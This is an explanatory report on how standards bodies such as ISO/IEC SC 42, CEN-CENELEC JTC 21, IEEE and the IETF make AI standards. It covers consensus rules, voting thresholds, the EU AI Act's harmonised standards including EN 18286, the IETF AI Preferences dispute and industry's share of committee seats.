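# How open consensus standards bodies have shaped and constrained AI governance norms

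## What standards bodies are and how their documents come to matter in law

A standards body is an organisation whose committees follow published procedures to write technical documents that anyone can use. Most of these documents cover mundane subjects such as paper sizes, screw threads and email protocols. Since 2016, several standards bodies have also written about artificial intelligence (AI). Their documents define AI terms and set out how a company should manage its AI systems and how engineers should handle ethical questions in design. Standards bodies do not pay their committee members, but the members' employers usually do.

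Six organisations matter most here. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, write AI standards through a joint committee, and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have their own. IEEE is a professional association of engineers, and the IETF writes the technical rules of the internet. Their documents are not binding in themselves, but some carry legal weight, above all in the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 leaves much of its technical detail to standards.

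### Standards and other kinds of rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standardisation, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated or continuous use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". Whether a document counts as a standard therefore depends as much on who adopted it as on what it contains. The regulation recognises ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union at international level, and CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI in Europe. IEEE and the IETF are not among them, so EU law places their documents in a separate category, "ICT technical specifications", although engineers call them standards.

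An AI governance norm is a broader concept. It is a shared expectation, binding or not, about how people should build, manage or use AI. One example is that employers should check a hiring system for bias before relying on it. A norm can appear in a statute, a standard or a company's own rules, and it can circulate for years before anyone writes it down.

A standard differs from laws, company policies and government frameworks mostly in how people make it. A legislature adopts a law, and courts enforce it. A company writes its own AI policy and can later drop it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, like a standard, but NIST staff settled the text after wide consultation, and no membership voted on it.

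Codes of practice are harder to classify. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, in a process organised by the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's published answers on AI standards describe such codes as practical compliance tools, similar to standards for the Act but without the legal benefit that certain European standards can bring. By late 2026 there was no alternative to the code for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not yet requested standards for them.

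A voluntary standard can gain legal weight when a customer writes it into a contract, a court treats it as evidence of what a careful company does, or a law attaches consequences to following it.

### Countries, companies and individuals as members

The members of ISO and IEC are countries, each represented by one national standards body, such as ANSI for the United States, DIN for Germany and AFNOR for France. Their joint AI committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42. Its parent committee for information technology, JTC 1, resolved to create it at a 2017 plenary in Vladivostok, and SC 42 first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). An engineer who wants to work on an SC 42 text joins a national committee, and the national body then nominates them to an international working group. Experts argue over wording in the working groups, but countries vote in the formal ballots. Other organisations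 can take part as liaisons, with access to documents but no vote. ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and IEEE among SC 42's liaisons. ANSI runs the secretariat, and an American, Wael Diab, has chaired the committee since its founding.

CEN and CENELEC follow the same national principle. Their members are the standards bodies of the 27 EU states and seven other countries, including the United Kingdom and Turkey. In 2021 they set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, with a secretariat at the Danish standards body. The committee's job is to adopt suitable international standards, many of them from SC 42, and to write European ones where European law or policy needs something different. Since a 2022 amendment to EU law, only representatives of the national bodies may accept a Commission request for a standard, open a new project to fulfil it or adopt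 the finished text. Companies therefore cannot vote directly on these decisions, although their employees can still sit on national committees.

IEEE is an association of individual engineers. In some of its standards projects each participant has a vote as an individual, while in others each participating organisation, such as a company or university, has one vote. The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and argue, officially as an individual and not for an employer, and the group's chairs judge when it has reached agreement. AI is a small part of the IETF's work. In 2022 the IETF standardised robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone, and in 2025 it opened a working group on how publishers can signal whether AI developers may use their content.

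Employers pay most of the cost of standards work, in salaries and travel, and public money covers some of the rest. The European Commission reports that StandICT.eu, an EU-funded fellowship programme, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European experts across information technology, and that CEN-CENELEC has received several grants specifically for the AI Act standards.

Standards bodies are funded in different ways. ISO and IEC depend on national members' dues and sales of standards. CEN and CENELEC receive dues and EU grants, and leave sales to the national bodies, for which they are an important source of income. IEEE also sells documents and subscriptions, though it offers a set of its AI ethics standards free. The IETF publishes all its documents free and relies on meeting fees, sponsors and the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation.

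### Requirements, recommendations and types of document

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation, which it may set aside and still conform. Suppose a draft says that a provider *shall* record every failure of its system. If the committee changes the verb to *should*, an auditor can no longer refuse a provider a certificate for ignoring it. IETF documents use capitalised "MUST" and "SHOULD" in a similar way.

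ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC each publish three main types of document, and a document's type is a good indication of how it might be used in law. A full standard has passed every stage of agreement and usually contains requirements. Each CEN or CENELEC member must adopt a European Standard (EN) as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. ISO's members have no such duty. A technical specification can also contain requirements, but a committee chooses this form when the subject is immature or there is too little agreement for a full standard. A technical report only provides information. JTC 21 is writing one as a guide to its own AI Act standards, and StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the draft as a text that contains no requirements and cannot create a presumption of conformity.

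### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, followed the usual path for an international standard. SC 42 set up an advisory group for it at its Tokyo meeting in October 2019. In April 2020 the committee approved a justification study, which ISO requires before work starts on a new management system standard. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, by October 2020 the project had an approved plan and had been assigned to SC 42's first working group.

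The next stage was drafting, in which a working group writes and rewrites the text and national bodies send comments, often hundreds of them, each with proposed wording. The group must deal with each comment. A more settled draft then goes out for enquiry, when national bodies vote on the whole document and many invite the public at home to comment. After revision there is normally a final ballot on a text that can no longer change in substance. ISO and IEC published 42001 in December 2023, a little over four years after the Tokyo meeting.

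### How an international standard becomes a European one

Two agreements keep the international and European bodies from writing the same standard twice. ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991. The Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC replaced the older Dresden Agreement in 2016. Under both, a European body can adopt a finished international text, or the two sides can develop a text together, in which case one committee leads and both memberships vote in parallel. CENELEC takes a far larger share of its standards from IEC than CEN takes from ISO.

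Under the agreements and the European duty to withdraw conflicting national standards, a text that American, Chinese and Japanese delegates help settle in SC 42 can become the national standard in 34 European countries. This has already happened with some foundational AI documents. AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* lists the European edition of SC 42's technical report on bias, alongside the European edition of ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for describing machine-learning systems.

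SC 42 formed a group in October 2022 to look for JTC 21 projects that the two committees could develop jointly, but two years later a newsletter from ETUC (2024), the European trade union confederation, reported that JTC 21 had declined joint development for two key standards that the AI Act needs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) also allows the use of ISO and IEC texts only where they fit the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions. The Commission had already found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management, so JTC 21 wrote a European standard, EN 18286, in its place.

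### The EU route from request to presumption

Since 1985, much EU product law has stated only "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve, and left the technical means to standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI adopts at the Commission's request to support such a law. EN 18286 is the first standard to complete this process for the AI Act.

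The process begins with a request from the Commission, which sets the content and a deadline after consulting the member states, the standards organisations and the four EU-funded groups that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. CEN and CENELEC then have one month to accept or refuse. The first AI request, M/593, dates from May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and set a deadline of April 2025. The second, M/613, replaced it on 23 June 2025 to match the final text of the Act. It gave CEN and CENELEC about ten weeks, until 31 August, but they missed both deadlines. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a sales listing for EN 18286, links that standard to both requests.

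The 2025 request covers ten areas, each linked to an AI Act article on high-risk systems, the category subject to the Act's detailed product requirements.

| Area | AI Act article |
|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 |
| Data and data governance | 10 |
| Record keeping through logs | 12 |
| Transparency and information for those who deploy a system | 13 |
| Human oversight | 14 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) |
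| Robustness | 15(4) |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) |
| Quality management by providers | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own, and the European Commission wants the other standards to cover it, particularly the one on quality management. The request also bars harmonised standards from contradicting the Act's definitions. Where a standard's wording merely differs, the Act's definition prevails. Each standard must include an annex, called Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the legal provisions they support and states which relevant provisions the standard does not cover.

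The standards bodies write the drafts. JTC 21's second working group drafted EN 18286, under a convenor from Small Business Standards, the EU-funded group for small firms. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write them. In February 2025 the Commission also reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act together, and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. Outsiders see much less, because CEN-CENELEC's rules allow only participating bodies to see working documents. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, concerns the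 drafting stage.

The public can comment on a draft standard during the enquiry, which opened for the draft of EN 18286 on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. National bodies run the enquiry in their own countries. DIN (2026) published the draft in German and English on 20 February 2026, took comments until 20 April and sold copies from €149.80. Organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 can comment directly. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith counts 17 of these organisations, including the consumer group ANEC and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies.

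A formal vote normally follows the enquiry, but CEN and CENELEC made an exception for AI under time pressure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, as an exceptional and temporary measure, a draft with a positive enquiry result can skip the formal vote and go on to publication. JTC 21 then takes up the enquiry comments in the next version, so a sound objection may change only the second edition, after companies have begun to build their procedures around the first.

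CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission then had to decide whether the text met the law's requirements. In many sectors it hires outside consultants for this assessment. For AI it relies on staff in its AI Office and its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, who use the consultants' checklist. The Commission says the criteria include wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, tests that others can reproduce, and requirements that address the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The last criterion suits a standard for a machine better than one for quality management, which is about how a company organises itself.

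If the assessment is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard, giving its title and number but not its text, in the EU's Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

A voluntary standard gains legal effect when it is cited. Under the presumption of conformity, a provider whose system meets a cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. A provider can ignore the standard, but it then has to show that its own solution satisfies the law, which is harder. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, which is why Annex Z matters.

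EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, but the 2025 request mentions only Articles 9 to 15 when it restates the Act's rule on presumption of conformity. The Commission evidently thinks a standard can give that presumption for Article 17 too, because it told the Ombudsman that it had tested ISO/IEC 42001 against that article to see whether the standard could do so.

If the European Parliament or a member state formally objects that a cited standard falls short of the law, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If no adequate standard is produced, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient.

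Lawmakers moved the deadlines instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists the late standards among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, so the duty that the first cited standard supports does not yet apply to anyone.

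### Main AI documents, 2016 to 2026

- December 2016: IEEE released the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a discussion document on ethics in AI.
- September 2021: IEEE published IEEE 7000, a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design.
- 2022: SC 42 completed ISO/IEC 22989, on concepts and terminology, and ISO/IEC 38507, on what AI means for an organisation's governing body.
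- February 2023: ISO/IEC 23894, guidance on AI risk management, appeared.
- May 2023: the Commission issued its first AI standardisation request, M/593.
- December 2023: ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001.
- July 2024: the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal.
- 2025: SC 42 added ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission issued M/613 in June.
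- 2026: CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 and EN 18274, on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The Commission cited EN 18286 in October. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as still under development.

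## What counts as consensus, and what it does to a text

ISO, IEC, CEN, CENELEC, IEEE and the IETF all adopt standards by consensus, and none of them defines consensus as unanimity. But their definitions and voting rules differ. These determine how many opponents it takes to block a text, and therefore how much a committee must concede to get it adopted.

### Definitions

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement in which no important part of the interests concerned sustains its opposition on a substantial issue. The committee must also have tried to take all views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. The definition comes from a shared vocabulary, ISO/IEC Guide 2, and the two bodies' joint procedural rules, the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), repeat it. CEN uses the same definition, and its guide for national bodies, *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, distinguishes consensus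 from unanimity, which means that nobody votes against.

The wording leaves a lot to judgement. Opposition counts as sustained only if someone has voiced it at a minuted meeting, an important part of a concerned interest maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The committee's leaders decide case by case which interests are concerned. They could treat a consumer group's only expert as representing an important interest or as one dissenter among forty, and that decision matters a good deal in committees where industry holds many of the seats.

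The IETF works by rough consensus. David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who had overseen the design of internet protocols in the 1980s, gave the idea its motto in 1992, when he told an IETF meeting that the organization rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". Under the IETF's 1998 working-group rules, 51% support is too little for rough consensus and 99% is more than enough, and the chair decides whether anything in between qualifies.

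Resnick (2014) explained in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282) that a chair should find rough consensus once the group has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. Suppose a hundred engineers favour a protocol and five object that it will fail on busy networks. If nobody can answer the objection, there is no rough consensus, despite the large majority. If the group shows that the failure will not occur, or explains why it accepts the risk, the chair can declare rough consensus while the five still object. By the same logic, five people who support a text can prevail over a hundred who arrive to oppose it without a new argument.

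Chairs often ask people in the room to hum for the option they prefer. A hum shows roughly how strong each side is without producing a count that anyone can cite as a result. Resnick wants chairs to use it to find out where the objections lie, so that discussion can start there. He wrote because IETF groups were moving towards voting. People were also leaving the groups, believing that consensus had produced what he called "horrible compromises to satisfy everyone's pet peeve". He thinks such compromises show that a group has not been using rough consensus.

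One IETF participant objected in *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) that the draft of RFC 7282 changed IETF practice while appearing to describe it. The older rules let the group's "dominant view" prevail, as long as the chair did not mistake loudness or persistence for dominance. RFC 7282 is informational and does not bind chairs, so both readings remain in use.

IEEE defines consensus largely by vote thresholds. The IEEE Standards Association assembles a group of voters for each standard. At least 75% of them must return a ballot, abstentions must make up less than 30% of the ballots, and at least 75% of the votes for or against must be in favour. The drafters must respond to the comments that come with negative votes and send any unresolved ones back to the whole group, whose members can then change their votes.

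### Thresholds and a worked ballot

ISO and IEC apply the same test to a standard at the enquiry and the final ballot. The European thresholds come from CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026).

| Document | What approval takes |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| ISO/IEC technical specification | Two-thirds of participating members' votes |
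| ISO/IEC technical report | A simple majority of participating members' votes |
| CEN standard or technical specification | 55% of votes, from countries with 65% of the population of all those voting |
| CENELEC standard or technical specification | A simple majority of votes, and 71% of votes weighted by country |
| IEEE standard | 75% of ballots returned, and 75% of votes for or against in favour |
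| IETF standard | No vote; the chairs, and later the IETF's steering group, judge rough consensus |

Participating members are the countries that have committed to active work in a committee and have a duty to vote. Suppose that 33 of them vote on a draft AI standard, with 20 for, 8 against and 5 abstaining. Abstentions do not count, which leaves 28 votes. The draft has more than the two-thirds support it needs, with 71% in favour, but it fails because 29% voted against and the limit is a quarter. If one of the opposing countries had voted in favour, the draft would have passed, because 7 votes out of 28 are exactly a quarter, which is within the limit.

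If only participating members vote, the two-thirds test is redundant, because a draft with no more than a quarter of votes against it has at least three-quarters in favour. The test can affect the result when national bodies outside the committee also vote, because their votes count only towards the limit on opposition. If four of those bodies had voted for the draft, the 8 negative votes would have been a quarter of the 32 cast, and the draft would have passed.

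ISO and IEC also disregard a negative vote that comes without technical comments. If two of the eight countries gave no technical comments, the count would be 20 to 6 and the draft would pass. A country that opposes an AI standard on ethical grounds therefore has to present its objection as a technical defect in the text.

The committee may recirculate a failed draft as a technical specification, a weaker document that needs two-thirds of participating members' votes and has no separate limit on opposition. The 20 votes that could not pass the draft as a standard would be enough to pass it as a specification.

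Under CEN's rules the same 20 votes would easily clear 55%, and the result would then depend on how populous the eight opposing countries were. Standards that the European Commission has requested face another count. According to CEN's *Voting policy*, CEN and CENELEC comply with a 2022 change in EU law by separately counting the votes of a core group, which they call "blue-type" members. If the core group approves a standard, it passes even when the full membership rejects it, but members outside the group then have to adopt it only if they voted for it. If the full membership approves a standard and the core group does not, the matter goes to the technical board, where the core group has the last word.

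### Who judges, and who can appeal

Before any of these ballots, someone has to decide that a draft is ready. In ISO/IEC, the convenor of a working group steers the experts towards an agreed draft, and the chair of the parent committee decides, after consulting the committee manager, whether the countries have reached consensus. ISO/IEC make the committee's leaders solely responsible for that judgement. They must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but it is not a veto, and they may record it and proceed. If they are unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote can settle the matter. The chair of a CEN-CENELEC committee makes the same judgement, but there a majority of the members can decide a doubtful case. The committee must then record any sustained opposition, including that of partner organisations, which have no vote.

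Only a national body can appeal against an ISO or IEC decision, so an expert from a civil-society group who loses an argument in SC 42 needs one to take up the case. The national body has eight weeks to appeal. An appeal about SC 42 goes first to its parent committee, JTC 1, and can go on to the technical management boards of ISO and IEC and finally to their councils. The national body must argue that the committee broke the rules or acted against the interests of international trade or of public concerns such as safety, health or the environment. This list is open-ended but does not mention fundamental rights. An appeal about the content of a draft must also raise a question of principle or a danger to the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote.

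At CEN and CENELEC, the technical boards rule on appeals. At the IETF, any participant can appeal, first to the working group's chairs, then to the supervising area director, then to the steering group, and then to the Internet Architecture Board.

### Rough consensus on AI preferences

The IETF publishes its drafts, minutes and mailing lists, so outsiders can follow how it handles a contested AI question. Its AI Preferences working group, which started in January 2025, is defining terms for websites to state how AI developers may use their content. Its charter, on the IETF page *AI Preferences (aipref)*, requires a vocabulary, ways to attach it to content (for example through robots.txt) and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. The charter excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training, so the group can define what a publisher's refusal means, but others will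 have to enforce it.

The IETF first gave its AI Preferences group a deadline of 31 August 2025. The IETF's *AI Preferences* minutes from a July meeting in Madrid show that the group still hoped to submit its drafts in August and wanted something "good enough to be shipped quickly". The main obstacle was a category called "ai-use", which covered any use of content as input to a trained model, such as a chatbot reading a news article to answer a question.

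Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) gives the fullest account of the dispute. The policy organisation was a party to it, because it wrote the original proposal and its Paul Keller co-edits the vocabulary, but it reports both sides. Supporters said publishers wanted to control such uses and expected to build businesses on them. Opponents said a category this broad would reach almost any interaction with a web page once AI was part of ordinary software, including tools for disabled readers. They also feared that lawmakers would turn the preferences into legal duties, and pointed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers to respect robots.txt. Open Future replied that the code's provision covers only model training.

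The editors tried to save the term by making the whole vocabulary easier for companies to disregard. They added that a company "MAY" respect a preference, and listed reasons not to, including free expression, education, research and accessibility. According to Open Future, these changes had no noticeable effect on the opposition. On 8 August 2025 the chairs wrote that they saw no path to consensus on the term in the foreseeable future, and told the editors to remove it for now.

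Removing it did not produce agreement on the rest. The chairs issued a last call, the IETF's final check for objections within a group, which ran until 18 September, according to the subject line of co-chair Nottingham's email *Re: WG Last Call* (2025). The last call failed, and at a meeting in Zürich soon afterwards the group began again from a different principle. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2025) describes this as a move from categories based on what goes into an AI system to categories based on what comes out. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) for November records that the group was effectively "back to square one", with a new deadline of August 2026.

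By March 2026 the new output category had also drawn criticism. Mark Nottingham told a meeting that the group had removed many of the contentious terms and that little happened between meetings, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). He and his co-chair were now aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product". In the minutes of the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), participants even disagreed over whether "training" should include fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose.

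The result so far is *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft dated 19 August 2026. It has two categories, model training and search, down from five in the July 2025 draft. Training now covers only models that generate synthetic content, whereas the earlier category covered machine learning in general. Search excludes AI summaries, and training does not cover them either, so a publisher that wants search engines to list its articles but not summarise them has no standard way to say so. According to a note at the top, the contents do not reflect the group's consensus. The vocabulary was therefore still a working document when the second deadline arrived, a year after the first.

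### Does consensus weaken norms?

The working group's history fits a more general argument against consensus. Opponents of a demanding rule can hold out for concessions, and the easiest ones to make are changes in wording. A committee can turn a requirement into a recommendation, ask for a documented procedure instead of a result, or choose a word such as "appropriate" that each side can read in its own way. Over hundreds of comments, the text would drift towards whatever the committee's least willing participants can accept.

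Opponents have less formal power to hold out than this argument assumes. ISO chairs can record an objection and proceed, IETF chairs can overrule an objection once the group has answered it, and blocking a draft in the worked ballot took eight of 28 countries. Opponents' leverage comes mainly from delay. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (December 2025) reports that JTC 21's working group on risk management was completing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider decisions on a single draft. Someone has to read and answer each request, and a participant who would be content with no standard loses nothing by waiting.

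The evidence only partly supports the claim that committees reach agreement by softening the wording. In the AI Preferences group, the editors softened the text, but this didn't win over the opponents, and the chairs then dropped the disputed term. JTC 21's risk management group set aside contributions for a catalogue of AI risks to finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in a separate project in 2026. In both cases the text mainly lost scope, which is easy to miss in a finished standard because nothing in it shows what was left out.

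Voting thresholds add pressure in the same direction. At ISO and IEC, a technical specification needs less support than a standard, and a technical report needs even less, so a committee that cannot agree on binding text can easily publish something milder. CEN and CENELEC allow only one repeat of the public enquiry. If the repeat also shows a lack of consensus, the committee must abandon the project or consider publishing another type of document.

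Consensus does not always produce mild texts. ETUC reported in its November issue that the responsible JTC 21 working group agreed unanimously on 14 October 2025 on the draft of EN 18286, which sets requirements for a company's procedures. The AI Act itself requires providers to have a quality management system, so the choice of procedure over outcome came from the legislature rather than the consensus process.

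A proper test would be to follow one standard through its drafts and count the requirements that became recommendations. Outsiders would find this difficult for ISO and CEN-CENELEC. ISO/IEC forbid participants to comment publicly on the positions others took in meetings, and secretaries must destroy any recording once the committee has approved the minutes. The evidence for weakening comes disproportionately from the IETF because the IETF works in public, and this one case doesn't show how common the pattern is elsewhere.

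Defenders of consensus reply that people follow rules they have helped to agree, and that objections expose mistakes. The IETF case supports the second claim. Opponents of the broad "ai-use" category noticed that a site using it to refuse AI would also have refused software that captions its videos for deaf users. The strength of the first claim depends on what other reasons people have to comply. A preference signal without enforcement is useless if AI developers ignore it, so their agreement is worth compromising for. A standard cited under the AI Act already gives people a reason to follow it, because compliance brings a presumption of conformity. Its drafters have less need to secure goodwill and more need to catch errors, since the presumption applies even if the text is flawed.

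### What replaces running code

Clark's motto paired rough consensus with running code. If two teams build software from the same specification and the programs work together, that settles much of the argument about the text. The AI Preferences vocabulary can partly pass this kind of test. Two programs can read "train-ai=n" in a file and correctly report that the publisher disallows training, but neither can show that a developer left the content out of its training data. The August 2026 draft makes the terms somewhat more testable by defining its categories by observable outcomes rather than by how a system works inside.

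Fairness is harder because people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about which one should count. Suppose a hiring tool scores applicants from two groups, and a larger share of one group would do the job well. Unless the tool predicts perfectly, a given score cannot indicate the same chance of success in both groups while the groups also have equal rates of wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance. Testing the tool can reveal this conflict, but the committee still has to choose which kind of equality to require. Resnick's procedure is also less effective here, because experiments can help answer the objection that a protocol will fail on busy networks but not the objection that a standard has chosen the wrong kind of equality.

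A committee could get closer to running code for human oversight by requiring a provider to plant known errors in a system's output and measure how many the supervisors catch. It could then use the data to debate the pass mark. The committee would learn much less from an audit that checks only whether the provider has appointed and trained a supervisor.

In Europe, the European Commission assesses draft standards against the AI Act, which partly serves the purpose of running code. According to ETUC, the Commission reviewed JTC 21's cybersecurity draft in late 2025 and found that it needed improvements before it could give a presumption of conformity, and the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. Such a review can find vague wording and missing legal requirements, but it cannot show that a system built to the standard will be secure.

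### The shortcuts of October 2025

By the autumn of 2025 the standards for the AI Act were so late that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. At their meeting of 14 to 16 October they asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing these drafts would receive them for information and final comments. The boards also allowed publication straight after a positive enquiry vote. CEN-CENELEC said it aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

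The ordinary CEN-CENELEC rules already let a committee skip the formal vote, but only if the enquiry vote was positive and the committee had accepted no technical changes. That condition ensures that the published text matches the one national bodies voted on. Under the October decision, national bodies also get the text they approved, but enquiry comments are left for the next edition, so any mistakes the enquiry revealed are published too.

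Several members of JTC 21 warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). The drafts dealt largely with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where agreement was proving hardest, and critics said that a smaller drafting group weakened the principle of consensus on those subjects. CEN-CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft, that the enquiry remained open to everyone, and that it had consulted the four EU-funded stakeholder groups. According to ETUC, the JTC 21 chair responded with an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

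The two sides disagreed partly about what had caused the delay. ETUC reports that at JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials blamed it largely on a shortage of technical expertise and supported the measures. There is some evidence for this, since the group working on datasets was still appealing for contributions. But a shortage of experts does not explain the 400 requests for reconsideration on risk management, where many people had views and time to submit them. A small drafting group makes better use of scarce experts, but when the delay comes from disagreement, such a group mostly moves the argument to the enquiry. Under the October rules, the committee can publish before it has dealt with the enquiry comments.

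Participants in Copenhagen also saw a new delivery calendar, to be updated regularly, with strict time limits for resolving comments. Even so, several of the standards were still under development in late 2026, after lawmakers had postponed the duties those standards were meant to support.

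## Who takes part, and what openness amounts to

Standards bodies call their work open, which can mean that anyone may join a committee, that anyone may see its drafts, or that anyone may read the finished standard. Of the bodies covered here, only the IETF is open in all three ways.

| Body | Joining | Drafts | Finished standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Through a national body, which may charge a fee | Participants only, until the public enquiry | On sale |
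| CEN-CENELEC | Through a national body, or as a partner or liaison organisation | Participants only, until the public enquiry | On sale, with a right of public access to those cited in the Official Journal |
| IEEE | As an individual or an organisation, depending on the project; voters need membership or pay a fee | Participants and voters | On sale, apart from a free set on AI ethics |
| IETF | Anyone, free by mailing list; meetings charge a fee | Public | Free |

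### Joining, seeing drafts and reading the result

The national bodies that nominate experts to SC 42 and JTC 21 set their own terms for taking part. Organisations usually have to pay a membership fee first. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, explained this in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory. A multinational can easily afford the fee, and one with offices in several countries can join several national bodies.

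Smaller organisations may struggle to find out whom to ask. In the European Commission's July 2024 survey, *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of the 14 member states that replied had no office or contact person to help small firms, civil-society groups or academics take part. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to JTC 21's documents took nine months.

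An expert who joins a committee can read the drafts and minutes but has to be careful about discussing them. Under CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, participants must not reveal who other participants are or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes only that part of the rule. The fuller version that the European Commission gave the Ombudsman applies to the use of information not in the official minutes and allows disclosure with consent. Some participants nevertheless read the rule as a general ban, and one told Corporate Europe Observatory, "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee."

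The membership list on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform gives each expert's national body but not their employer. Even insiders therefore can't tell from the list whether an expert the French body nominated works for a university in Lyon or for Microsoft.

JTC 21 has published more about its work than most committees do. It has a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. In autumn 2024 its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, released a "dashboard" of several dozen projects, which he called a highly unusual step. According to ETUC, the editors of the risk management standard explained its structure to invited civil-society groups at an online workshop in April 2025. None of this gives the public access to drafts, minutes or participants' names. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), which closed an inquiry into the matter, the European Ombudsman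 found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) puts the typical price of a finished standard at €100 to €300. JTC 21 had about 35 projects at the time, so a company that bought all the resulting standards to find out which applied to it would have paid between €3,500 and €10,500. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards. The ruling should remove this cost for any standard the Commission cites under the AI Act, but it does not help people who want to read a draft while they can still change it.

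### Does industry hold most of the seats?

Critics argue that large technology companies have captured AI standardisation. They claim that companies hold most of the seats, that seats bring control of the text, and that companies use that control to weaken the rules.

The best-known evidence on seats comes from Corporate Europe Observatory. With no public membership list to work from, its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They added people whom other members' posts clearly described as involved, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles. They found 143 people:

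- 54 from companies
- 24 from consultancies
- 23 from academia and think tanks
- 13 from civil society
- 29 others, whom the report does not itemise

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. The researchers could not confirm every person's membership, but saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to declare it online. That is doubtful, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant has little to gain. People at large companies may also have reasons not to disclose their membership, so it is hard to say whether the 55% is too high or too low.

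The size of the committee limits how much the count can prove. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gave the number of registered experts as more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the researchers missed 57. Industry's share would then be 39% if none of the 57 came from companies or consultancies, and 67.5% if all of them did:

- lowest share: 78 / 200 = 39%
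- highest share: (78 + 57) / 200 = 67.5%

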